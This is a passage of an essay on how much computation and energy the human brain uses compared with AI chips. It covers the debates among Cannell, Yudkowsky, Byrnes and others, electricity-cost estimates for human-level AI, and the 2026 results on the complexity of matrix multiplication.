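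The brain would resemble the steel bridge if it did much of its work without erasing information. A computer can avoid erasure by using only reversible steps, which it could run backwards. For example, a machine that multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them with the product can recover the other by division. The physicist Charles Bennett began designing reversible procedures in 1973, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, a survey of the thermodynamics of computing. Riedel says that a method Bennett published in 1989 makes a large computation reversible while slowing it by a factor of only two or three. In principle, then, a brain could do an enormous amount of computation with very few erasures.

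Riedel doubts that the brain computes while erasing little information. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry information to the eye, and the brain has to reduce it to a choice between dodging left and right, which means discarding almost all of it. The physicist Jared Kaplan, another of Carlsmith's advisers, expects roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system, because a system can do little that is useful with a single bit before discarding it.

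A reversible brain would also need hardware that wastes almost no energy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, has said that building one would take engineering so precise that today's best devices would look like stone tablets beside it. He thinks some processes in the brain could be nearly reversible, though. Paul Christiano suggested that if evolution had found a reversible mechanism early on, brains might have relied on it from the start. But what biologists know about cells is evidence against this. For example, Riedel notes that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

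These facts about cells support Carlsmith's assumption better than the arguments about algorithms do. They also show how high the resulting cap is. The cap of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is about seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, Kaplan compared using this cap to bounding the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election by the population of the world. He still found it useful as a reply to people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching the brain would take a very detailed simulation of its chemistry.

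### Yudkowsky's half a million

Yudkowsky compares the brain with the same limit to show how much room there is for improvement. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he starts with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, which may be close to 100% efficient but is more than 1.5 billion years old and essential to all metabolism. Neurons are younger, and have to pump thousands of ions across each stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He estimates that this pumping makes the brain use about half a million times the energy that thermodynamics requires for its computation. The brain's software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons, so he expects it to be far from optimal too. This is one of his reasons for putting its efficiency below 1%.

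The dialogue doesn't show how Yudkowsky arrived at half a million, but a similar number is easy to derive. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules for the equivalent of each FLOP, about seven million times the Landauer limit. If a FLOP has to erase at least eight bits, the brain uses roughly 800,000 times the minimum energy. This ratio depends on how much computation the brain is assumed to do. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives ratios from 80 million down to 8,000. Levy and Calvert, using their own measure of what a neuron computes, found a ratio of about 10^8. All these figures are far above the limit, and Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near it.

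Yudkowsky's step from cells to software is much weaker. He attributes the gap between the enzyme and the neuron to how long evolution has had to work on each, but they also do different jobs. ATP synthase converts energy, while a neuron processes information. Riedel observes a similar contrast in human engineering, where power plants come close to their thermodynamic bounds but useful computers are nowhere near theirs, because computing with so little waste is extraordinarily hard. If that difficulty also explains why neurons fall short of ATP synthase, the shortfall is not evidence that evolution does badly at things it started recently.

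### Cannell's practical limit

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues that no working conventional computer can get close to the Landauer limit, and that a realistic limit is only about an order of magnitude below the brain's energy use. This matters to Cannell because it affects how much hardware could still improve after machines match the brain. Little improvement would remain if the brain is already near the practical limit, whereas a gap of six orders of magnitude would leave about two more decades of hardware progress, which an AI that took over the engineering might complete much faster.

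The Landauer limit, the textbook minimum energy for erasing a bit, is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell calculates that a switch working at that energy would give the wrong result 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it would fail 1% of the time, and at 1 electronvolt about once in 10^25 operations. A reliable bit therefore requires about 50 times the minimum energy.

For wiring, Cannell models a wire or nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each tile must use one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. Applying this model to all the fibres in the brain, at an average of ten bits per second, he gets about 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones.

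Synapses add a similar amount. On Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, and the number of ions that flow represents the result. That number fluctuates randomly by about its square root, or about 300 for 100,000 ions. This allows roughly 300 distinguishable levels, slightly more than the 256 that 8 bits can represent. Multiplying at this precision takes between 0.1 and 1 watt for all the brain's synapses together. Cannell also finds that 100,000 is close to estimates of how many ions cross the membrane at a typical synapse.

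Heat limits how much energy a designer could save by shortening the wires. Cannell assumes the brain gives off 10 watts through a surface of about a hundredth of a square metre, which is as intense as sunlight on the ground. A brain a tenth as wide giving off the same 10 watts would have to lose a hundred times as much heat through each square centimetre. The wiring and synapses together need a minimum of perhaps 1 or 2 watts, compared with Cannell's 10 for the brain.

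### The objections to Cannell

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the laws of thermodynamics require none of these energy losses. Holding a bit steady against noise takes energy, but a machine can in principle recover all but the Landauer minimum when it erases the bit. A designer also doesn't have to multiply by counting ions. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits and could use as little as 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's method uses about 6,000. Moving a bit doesn't have to use energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

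Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which, like brains, dissipate the energy of every bit they erase. He also thought DaemonicSigil had left out the many switches and connecting wires that a real digital multiplier needs. But he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". This concession changes the claim considerably, because a limit on conventional machines depends on what engineers invent. The two sides continued to disagree about reliability in the comments on *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit*, where Cannell objected that the average energy per erasure is not the energy needed to erase one particular bit reliably.

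In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's analysis, offered a prize for checking it. The discussion returned to Yudkowsky's point about ions. One participant pointed out that about 10,000 chemical messenger molecules carry each spike across a synapse, that thousands of ions then flow in and out, and that every one of these movements wastes energy. The participant questioned how such a system could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on a single bit. It stores the strength of the connection, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and experience with artificial networks suggests that the stored value needs about 8 bits of precision. The critic answered that this doesn't explain why a synapse should need 10,000 molecules to do the job.

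The model of wires fared worst. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at once, so there is no row of tiles copying a bit from one to the next. Chips do waste a lot of energy in their wires, but this is because they send signals at a much higher voltage than the wires need. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise, but an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch, and chip makers use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so using about 700 times the necessary voltage loses several hundred thousand times as much energy. Byrnes describes ways around this, such as microscopic mechanical switches that work at low voltages, but he does not expect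 manufacturers to adopt them soon.

A contest entry used a commercially available coaxial cable as a counterexample to Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre. It calculated from the published specifications of a 100-metre cable how much data the cable could carry and how much heat it would lose. The loss comes to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's bound. A physical bound on sending signals down a wire should hold for thick wires too, even though such a cable would not fit inside a chip or a brain.

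Gietelink Oldenziel announced four winners, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Gietelink Oldenziel judged the entries as a layman, by how far they advanced the debate. The arguments led the organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, to think the tile model "likely invalid", though much of what Cannell wrote about hardware trade-offs still seemed sensible.

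Cannell's claim therefore fails as a statement about thermodynamics, but it may still be roughly right about what evolution or present-day engineers could build from ordinary parts. A brain can use hundreds of thousands of times the Landauer minimum and still be hard to beat with cells or transistors. Byrnes's estimate of the losses in conventional chip wiring is not wildly different from Cannell's. David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, told Open Philanthropy in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 23, 2020* (2020) that the brain's huge energy use is grounds for presuming that evolution has highly optimised it.

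### Energy efficiency and computational efficiency

The dispute is about energy efficiency, or how much computation a machine does per joule, so resolving it either way would not settle how much computation an AGI needs. A forecaster who starts from the brain's FLOP/s needs to know the brain's computational efficiency, or how few operations it uses to do a given task.

A machine can use little energy per operation but perform more operations than it needs to, or the reverse. A computer that adds up the whole numbers from one to a million in turn performs 999,999 additions. With the formula n(n + 1)/2, it needs one addition, one multiplication and one division. Each operation uses a similar amount of energy in both cases, so a more efficient chip would reduce the energy used by the slow method but not the number of additions it performs.

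What a machine achieves with its energy depends on both:

tasks per joule = (operations per joule) × (tasks per operation)

We know roughly how much the brain accomplishes per joule, since people do what they do on 20 watts. That efficiency is the product of operations per joule and useful work per operation, and we can't observe how it divides between the two. If the brain performs 10^17 operations per second rather than 10^15, its cells are a hundred times more energy-efficient than the lower figure implies, but its software is a hundred times more wasteful, because it takes a hundred times as many operations to do the same things. Evidence that the brain gets many operations out of each joule therefore doesn't support the idea that it uses them sparingly.

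Even the number of operations attributed to the brain is partly a convention. As a comment on the award announcement points out, Carlsmith's figures describe a computer that models the brain, not computation measured inside the brain.

*Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves software aside, although Cannell does argue that the brain's circuits are efficient, partly because artificial networks trained on similar problems come to resemble them. A reader objected in the comments that brains and artificial networks might both be wasteful by orders of magnitude. Cannell argued more directly in the prize discussion that evolution had just as long to optimise the brain's wiring and learning rules as it had to optimise the hardware. Yudkowsky reasons in the same way but reaches the opposite conclusion, since both men judge the brain's software by how well they think evolution optimised its cells.

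Cannell's version has some merit, since natural selection favoured using fewer spikes as well as less energy per spike. But we can't infer from this pressure how close the brain comes to the best possible design, and evolution was limited to algorithms that slow, noisy neurons can run.

Ordinary computers are a counterexample to Yudkowsky's version of the argument. Carlsmith reports that digital chips use 10^5 to 10^6 times the Landauer minimum for each bit they erase, which is about the same as Yudkowsky's estimate for the brain. Yet these chips run sorting programs that come close to the mathematical minimum number of comparisons. Evolution could not replace ion channels with transistors, just as a programmer cannot change the laws of electronics, so the energy wasted in neurons is poor evidence about the algorithm they carry out.

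Neither Cannell's nor Yudkowsky's argument about physics determines r, the ratio of the operations an AGI needs to those the brain uses. If Cannell is right about conventional hardware, engineers will struggle to make ordinary chips that do the brain's operations on much less power than the brain, and hardware progress may slow at about the point where machines match it. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers can improve chips well beyond that point. Either outcome would affect the cost of running an AGI and how quickly its hardware could improve, but r could be a thousandth or a thousand in both cases. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post noted that an AI rewriting its own code would not change the thermodynamic efficiency of the chips it runs on. Likewise, improving the chips would not change how many operations the code needs.

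Physics does help limit estimates of the other factor in an AGI's requirement, the amount of computation the brain itself uses. If each FLOP erases one bit, as Carlsmith assumes, 20 watts is not enough to power 10^25 FLOP/s, so the chemistry inside neurons could not be performing that much uncounted computation.

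## Whether it matters that AI uses more energy than a brain

The brain runs on 20 watts, while the data centres behind modern AI draw many megawatts. People who doubt that machines will soon match human abilities often cite this gap. The comparison is broadly right, but neither of two 2026 articles that make it concludes that human-level AI is far off. Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* sets the brain's 20 watts against the thousands that large language models require. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use. *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* even expects AI to surpass the brain, because people can keep giving AI more hardware and power, while a brain is limited by its tissue.

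The sceptical conclusion follows only with another premise about how energy use would limit AI. The electricity might cost more than the work is worth, or it might be impossible to supply enough of it. Alternatively, the brain's low energy use might mean that it relies on an undiscovered principle. We can check each of these at least roughly, but only after deciding which energy figures to compare.

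### Which figures to compare

In *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* (2022), AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland notes that people often compare the energy used to train a large model with the power of a waking brain, although energy and power have different units. A running model corresponds to a waking brain, but it is less obvious what training corresponds to.

Hoogland compared AI training with evolution. Cotra had judged that the language model GPT-3 performs about as much computation per second as a bee's brain, and social insects had evolved by about 150 million years ago. Hoogland estimated that evolution had used between 10^38 and 10^44 FLOP by then, while GPT-3's training used about 3 × 10^23. On that comparison, machine learning is far more efficient than nature.

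Byrnes objected in the comments that training is much more like one person's lifetime of learning. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, only three times as many as GPT-3's training, so nearly all of Hoogland's gap disappears. Hoogland replied that Cotra's lifetime anchor was about 10^29 FLOP, which would still leave a large gap. But most of that figure is Cotra's allowance for the inefficiency of machine learning, so it can't be used to show that brains are inefficient. Another commenter, Slider, proposed research as the counterpart of evolution. On this view, the step from GPT-1 to GPT-3 resembles the creation of new brains from new combinations of DNA, and the energy it took should include the energy used by the brains of the computer scientists responsible.

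If training an AI model corresponds to a lifetime of human learning, the brain uses far less energy. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts. That is about 2 gigawatt-hours, or some 370 times the brain's total. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, nearly 60,000 times the brain's total. A training system that draws a gigawatt, roughly the size that leading companies were building for 2026, would use as much energy in three months as 400,000 brains use in 30 years.

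These ratios combine a difference in hardware with a difference in how much computation the learner does. Epoch AI put Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, xAI's computers did about 530 times as many operations as a brain does in 30 years, and each operation used about 110 times as much energy. Only the factor of 530 bears on how well the two learn. The split also depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the computers did only five times as many operations, and hardware accounts for almost all of the difference in energy use.

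The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued, also in the comments on Hoogland's essay, that a single lifetime is too low a figure for highly skilled work. Producing one world champion at the board game Go requires training a great many people who never become champions. Gwern's most conservative count includes only the tens of thousands of children who have studied full-time at Go schools. Including everyone who knows how to play raises the count to around a hundred million. DeepMind's program MuZero reached world-champion standard in one training run, and it keeps that ability, whereas a human champion loses the title within five or ten years. The brains of ten thousand students use about 17 gigawatt-hours over ten years, more than eight times as much as DeepSeek-V3's training.

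Slider answered that Go professionals also cook, file taxes and see in three dimensions, so their training produces much more than skill at Go. Gwern replied that nobody who wants a Go champion pays for those other abilities. Gwern's reply is fair if the question is what it takes to produce one skill, but Slider's objection is stronger for AGI, which has to do all those other things too.

### Joules per FLOP

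We can also compare brains and chips by the energy they use per operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 useful FLOP/s, which comes to 7 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP. For the brain, we divide 20 watts by whichever estimate of its FLOP/s we choose. The table does this for the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's range, and for a much higher estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s that some sceptics favour.

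| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Brain's joules per FLOP | Which is more efficient | H100 power needed to match it | Electricity per hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 | H100, by about 3 times | 7 watts | Under 0.1 cents |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 | Brain, by 35 times | 700 watts | 7 cents |
| 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 | Brain, by 3,500 times | 70 kilowatts | $7 |
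| 10^21 | 2 × 10^-20 | Brain, by 35 million times | 700 megawatts | $70,000 |

The H100 and the brain are equally energy-efficient if the brain performs about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. Nvidia's later B200 draws about 1,000 watts for 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which raises the break-even point to about 4.5 × 10^13. Whether chips already use less energy per operation than the brain therefore depends on how many FLOP/s the brain performs, which nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

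Real systems use more energy per FLOP than the table suggests, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and a data centre also has to power cooling and other equipment. The figures for Grok 4 work out at about 2 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, three times the H100's ideal. At that rate, machines would match the brain's energy efficiency only if the brain performed 10^13 FLOP/s.

Hoogland made a similar comparison using the supercomputer Fugaku, but it had several problems. An early version gave Fugaku's power as 3,030 megawatts, and a commenter looked it up and found it was about 30. The essay also gives Fugaku's energy per FLOP as 10^-11.5 joules, but 30 megawatts divided by 450 × 10^15 FLOP/s is 7 × 10^-11 joules, about 20 times as much. Byrnes recalled that graphics chips use far less energy per FLOP than supercomputers. Hoogland then found that the manufacturer's figures for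 a single Nvidia A100 implied about 4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP.

Hoogland's main argument that computers match brains in energy efficiency was that brains run on food, which is an inefficient way to use sunlight. Plants capture about 1% of the energy in sunlight and animals that eat them lose most of that, while a good solar panel captures 20%. Counting from the sunlight lowers the human brain's efficiency by two or three orders of magnitude, which roughly cancels its advantage over Fugaku. Slider replied that it is unfair to count losses in the gut against the brain, since nobody counts losses in solar panels against a processor. Another commenter called the food argument "basically cheating".

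The objection is right if the aim is to compare hardware. Hoogland reasonably argued that someone deciding whether to automate a job cares what the fuel costs, but prices are a better measure of that than sunlight. A person eats about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day. If that costs $10, food energy costs about $4 per kilowatt-hour, some 40 times as much as electricity at 10 cents.

### What the electricity would cost

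Byrnes replied to the sceptics that it wouldn't matter if a computer running a brain-like algorithm needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain, because the electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage.

An AI that used 10,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain would draw 200 kilowatts. That would cost $14 an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a low industrial price, and $20 at 10 cents. So Byrnes is right where power costs 7 cents and the minimum wage is $15, but not at 10 cents, and not against the US federal minimum of $7.25. At 10 cents, a brain's 20 watts would cost 0.2 cents an hour. A $20 wage is 10,000 times that, so 10,000 is about the break-even point, and an AI could use far more energy than a brain and still compete with a paid worker. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* made the same point, guessing that an AI agent would need about 1 kilowatt and that human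 workers cost four or five orders of magnitude more than their raw energy.

Byrnes left out the price of the computer. 200 kilowatts can run about 290 H100s at 700 watts each. If each H100 costs $25,000 and lasts four years, the chips cost about $200 an hour, at least ten times as much as their electricity. So a machine that needed 10,000 times the brain's power would be too expensive for minimum-wage work, though mostly because of the hardware. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 would be enough, and it would cost less than a dollar an hour, including power.

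Supplying enough power is a separate problem. One 200-kilowatt worker is easy to power, but a hundred million of them would draw 20 terawatts, about as much energy as humanity now uses for everything. At 700 watts each, the same workforce would need 70 gigawatts, which would take many power stations but is within reach of a large country. If human-level AI needed a lot of power, energy would limit how widely people could use it long before it stopped them from building the first one. On the nearer-term shortage in the United States, Ho and colleagues argue in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong about America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

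Everyday use of AI already takes little energy. Elsworth and colleagues at Google found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and data-centre overheads. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person would need longer than that to write an equally good answer, the person's brain uses more energy than the machine. The median prompt is short, and an agent that works on a program for hours uses far more. Still, comparing the power draw of a whole data centre with that of one brain is misleading, because a data centre answers a great many people at once.

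### Whether the gap shows that an idea is missing

Hoogland agreed with Byrnes about the cost but still thought a very efficient brain would be evidence that AGI was further away and needed more theoretical breakthroughs. Byrnes asked what Hoogland would think if Intel announced carbon-nanotube transistors that used a tenth of the energy per FLOP. The energy gap between brains and chips would shrink, but nobody would have learned anything about how to build a mind. If narrowing the gap this way would not bring the breakthroughs nearer, the gap was a poor measure of how far off they were.

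Hoogland answered with the example of bats, which can detect timing differences as short as 10 nanoseconds with neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second. Extra energy and computation would not be enough to achieve this with such slow neurons, so the bat must have very clever circuitry. An efficient brain might likewise have a structure quite unlike today's neural networks.

The bat is a good example of clever design, but the evidence comes from comparing what the bat achieves with what its neurons can do, and has little to do with energy. The energy gap between AI and the brain doesn't by itself show whether the brain as a whole does its work with few operations. Neither does Cannell's case for efficient neurons, which one commenter recommended to Hoogland. Hoogland admitted to being confused and left the question open.

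### The case that energy and hardware will stop AGI

If the brain performs far more computation than Carlsmith thinks, running an AGI could be extremely expensive. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer (2023) make the most detailed argument of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They are forecasting AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, so a superhuman system that cost more would not count. They estimate the brain's useful computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Matching the top of that range takes a million H100s, which draw 700 megawatts, or about $70,000 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer allow for progress in chips and software by 2043, but they give only a 16% chance that running a human-equivalent AI will cost less than $25 an hour. They multiply this by their probabilities for other conditions, such as suitable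 algorithms and cheap robots, to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

The step from brain to machine is the weak point. In the forum discussion of the paper, Christiano asked whether it assumed about 10^7 FLOP/s for every synapse. As he understood it, the number came from the computation needed to train a network to imitate a neuron's behaviour fairly precisely, and he saw no reason why an AI would need to imitate neurons. Sanders replied that they did not think precise simulation was necessary. But then it is hard to see why the computation needed for simulation should determine the price of an AGI.

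Christiano also tested the rule on a task that machines can already do. If replacing a human brain takes 10^7 FLOP/s per synapse, then replacing the part that handles vision should take a similarly enormous model. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's figures imply that the small share of the brain Carlsmith assigned to classifying images performs between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith extrapolated from real image classifiers and estimated that matching human performance on the task takes only about 10^12, so the rule looks too high by at least four orders of magnitude. The top of the range also conflicts with physical limits. Christiano calculated that 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers would use 5 watts even at the Landauer limit, and that 10^21 would use about 50 watts, which is more than the brain uses. Sanders denied believing that the brain runs anywhere near the limit, but did not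 explain how to reconcile that with the estimate.

Their argument is stronger when they treat cost as part of the question. Anyone who accepted their figure for the brain would find their odds reasonable, and Carlsmith himself gives up to a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods of running large models on modest hardware, had reached a similar figure for the brain in 2015. Dettmers treated each neuron as a small neural network, because its branches process signals before they reach the cell body, and arrived at just over 10^21 FLOP/s, which he meant as a lower bound. Almost all of that comes from the cerebellum, which has about three-quarters of the brain's neurons. But Dettmers says the cerebrum carries out almost all the important functions, so the total is a strange measure of what intelligence needs.

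In 2015 Dettmers considered power the biggest obstacle to faster computers. The fastest computer at the time, China's Tianhe-2, used 24 megawatts, which cost about $23 million a year. It ran at only a third of its capacity, partly because electricity was expensive. On a benchmark chosen to resemble practical work, it achieved 0.58 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so computers would have to double in speed 21 times to match the brain. Dettmers thought this might happen by 2037 if computers kept improving at their best pace, but that 2078 or later was more realistic.

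At Tianhe-2's efficiency on that benchmark, 10^21 FLOP/s would have taken more than 40 terawatts, about twice humanity's energy use. At the efficiency of Grok 4's training, it would take about 2 gigawatts. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the benchmark was designed to be hard for supercomputers and AI chips do less precise arithmetic. Even so, the power needed to match a very high estimate of the brain's computation has fallen from an impossible amount to one that is very large but possible. Dettmers also doubted that anyone could justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer, but by 2026 companies were building systems that needed one.

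Ten years later, Dettmers made a different argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), which begins from the fact that "computation is physical". A computer has to bring data together before it can work on them, and moving data takes more resources as the distance grows. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help much less with movement, so memory already takes up most of a modern chip. Dettmers sees a parallel in biology. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and if human brains were any bigger, her gut could not absorb enough food for both.

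Dettmers argues that graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more computation. Exponential improvement in chips used to offset this, but without it the cost of each step rises steeply. In December 2025, Dettmers estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

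Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu estimates that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that systems serving users often use less than 10%. He adds that the models available then had been trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of newer ones. Fu and Dettmers debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Dettmers again stressed the resources needed to move data, and Fu stressed the performance that engineers were leaving unused.

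Fu's reply is correct but limited. Going from 20% to full use would be a fivefold gain, and nobody gets all of it. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Epoch AI measured, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of growth. Fu's figures suggest that any hardware limit is further off than Dettmers thinks, but they do not rule one out.

How much such a limit would matter depends on how much computation AGI needs. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run one, existing chips can do it on 700 watts, and it makes little difference if chips never improve again. Training is more demanding. At the efficiency of Grok 4's training, the 10^31 FLOP of Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis would take about 6,000 terawatt-hours, a fifth of the electricity the world generates in a year. The 3 × 10^34 FLOP of the medium-horizon hypothesis would take about 600 years of the world's electricity. If Dettmers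 is right about chips and Cotra was right about 2020 methods, only better algorithms could make most of those requirements feasible. Energy would then be a real constraint because training needs so much computation, not because a brain uses only 20 watts.

### What machines get for the extra energy

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital computers use so much energy partly because they can copy what they learn. A digital program runs identically on any suitable machine, so what it has learned survives when the hardware breaks. To make this possible, engineers run transistors at high power so that each gives a clean 0 or 1, and then use many transistors to multiply two numbers.

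An analogue device could do the multiplication with far less energy. If a voltage represents one number and the conductance of a component represents the other, the resulting current is their product, and currents that meet in a wire add together. But no two analogue devices are exactly alike. A network that learned on one would rely on the quirks of that device's components, and its settings would be useless on another. Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because the knowledge dies with the hardware, and suggests that it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion parameters on a few watts.

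Brains are mortal in this sense. Nobody can copy the strengths of one person's synapses into another's head, so people have to pass on knowledge by talking and showing. In later talks, Hinton estimated that a typical sentence carries only about a hundred bits of information. Digital copies of a model can each learn from different data and then directly share the changes to all their parameters.

Training Grok 4 used as much energy as nearly 60,000 brains do in 30 years, but the company had to train it only once, while people who need the same knowledge each have to learn it separately. If the model can do a job, then by a rough estimate, once more than about 60,000 copies are running, training it has used less energy than the people it replaces used to learn. Companies run popular models for many millions of users. This comparison applies only to work that the model does as well as a person,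 and it leaves out the energy needed to run the model.

Hinton's argument explains part of the energy gap even if the brain's algorithm is no better, because the same learning procedure would use more energy on hardware built for exact copying. The argument does not establish how many operations the procedure requires.

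## Why the computation a task needs depends on the algorithm

The number of operations a task takes depends on the method as well as the task. For example, the whole numbers from one to a million can be added one by one, or summed with a formula that takes only a few operations. Counting the operations in a working system, whether a program or a brain, shows only that this many operations are enough. Showing that the task cannot be done with fewer requires proving a lower bound that holds for every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Such proofs are hard to find, and one that mathematicians had wanted for decades arrived only in November 2026.

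### The example of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. When two matrices each have n rows and n columns, the method taught in school computes each number in the result as a sum of n products. The result contains n² numbers, so the method takes n³ multiplications, or about 1.07 billion when n is 1,024.

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the school method's eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so a large matrix can be split into quarters, and those into quarters again, saving an eighth of the multiplications at every level. Doubling n then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, so the total grows as n^2.807. The 1,024-row example takes about 282 million multiplications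 with this method, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

Over the next half-century, mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot fall below 2, because the result has n² entries to fill in, but many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof, produced by an internal AI model, that methods exist with exponents as close as one likes to 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) shows that no combination of the same ingredients can do better, though a different approach might.

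On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method of multiplying matrices built from the four arithmetic operations has an exponent below 9/4. As Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the proof relies on a different task, checking lists for repeated entries. A network that does this needs at least a certain number of components. If a matrix multiplication method had a lower exponent, one could use it to merge many of these networks into one smaller than that minimum, which is impossible.

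The minimum computation needed to check a list for duplicates was hard to prove. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that researchers had tried for decades to find a problem of this kind whose circuits must grow faster than the list. Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared the subject to a black hole that had swallowed research since the early 1970s. Since this result took so long, nobody is likely to prove soon how much computation it takes to hold a conversation or run a company.

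Even with the exponent settled, the number of operations a computer performs depends on the method. For 1,024 rows, the November paper gives a minimum of about 3 million multiplications and divisions. Strassen's method uses nearly a hundred times as many, and the school method about 360 times as many. Someone who knew only the school method could have counted its operations correctly and still overestimated the requirement by that factor of 360.

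The new methods do not close this gap in practice. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches 9/4. Its basic step combines polynomials so that c multiplications yield c + 2 results, one of them partial, though the inputs become slightly longer. Repeating the step in more variables compounds the saving. But Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save work only on matrices far bigger than anyone multiplies. Programs that train neural networks mostly use the school method, which suits the way graphics chips move data.

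The count also depends on what the task is. For example, the task might be only to check whether a proposed matrix product is correct. According to *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026), checking it with certainty has the same exponent as computing it. But a random check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s takes only about n² operations. It multiplies the original matrices and the proposed answer by a random column of numbers and compares the results. A wrong answer passes at most half the time, so twenty independent checks let one through less than once in a million. People tolerate far more errors than that in most of what they do, so even a proven minimum for doing a task perfectly might not apply to doing it as well as a person.

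### Why a machine might need fewer operations than a brain

Without a lower bound on the computation intelligence needs, arguments about r, the ratio of the operations an AGI needs to those the brain uses, have to start from the properties of brains and computers. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really knew how could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. His reasons concern speed, precision and how long intelligence had to evolve.

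A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and even the specialised neurons that bats use for echolocation reach only about 1,000. Under what neuroscientists call the "100-step rule", anything the brain does in the time it takes to recognise something must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence every second. It can imitate a thousand slow processors by doing their work in turn, but they cannot imitate it if each step needs the result of the one before.

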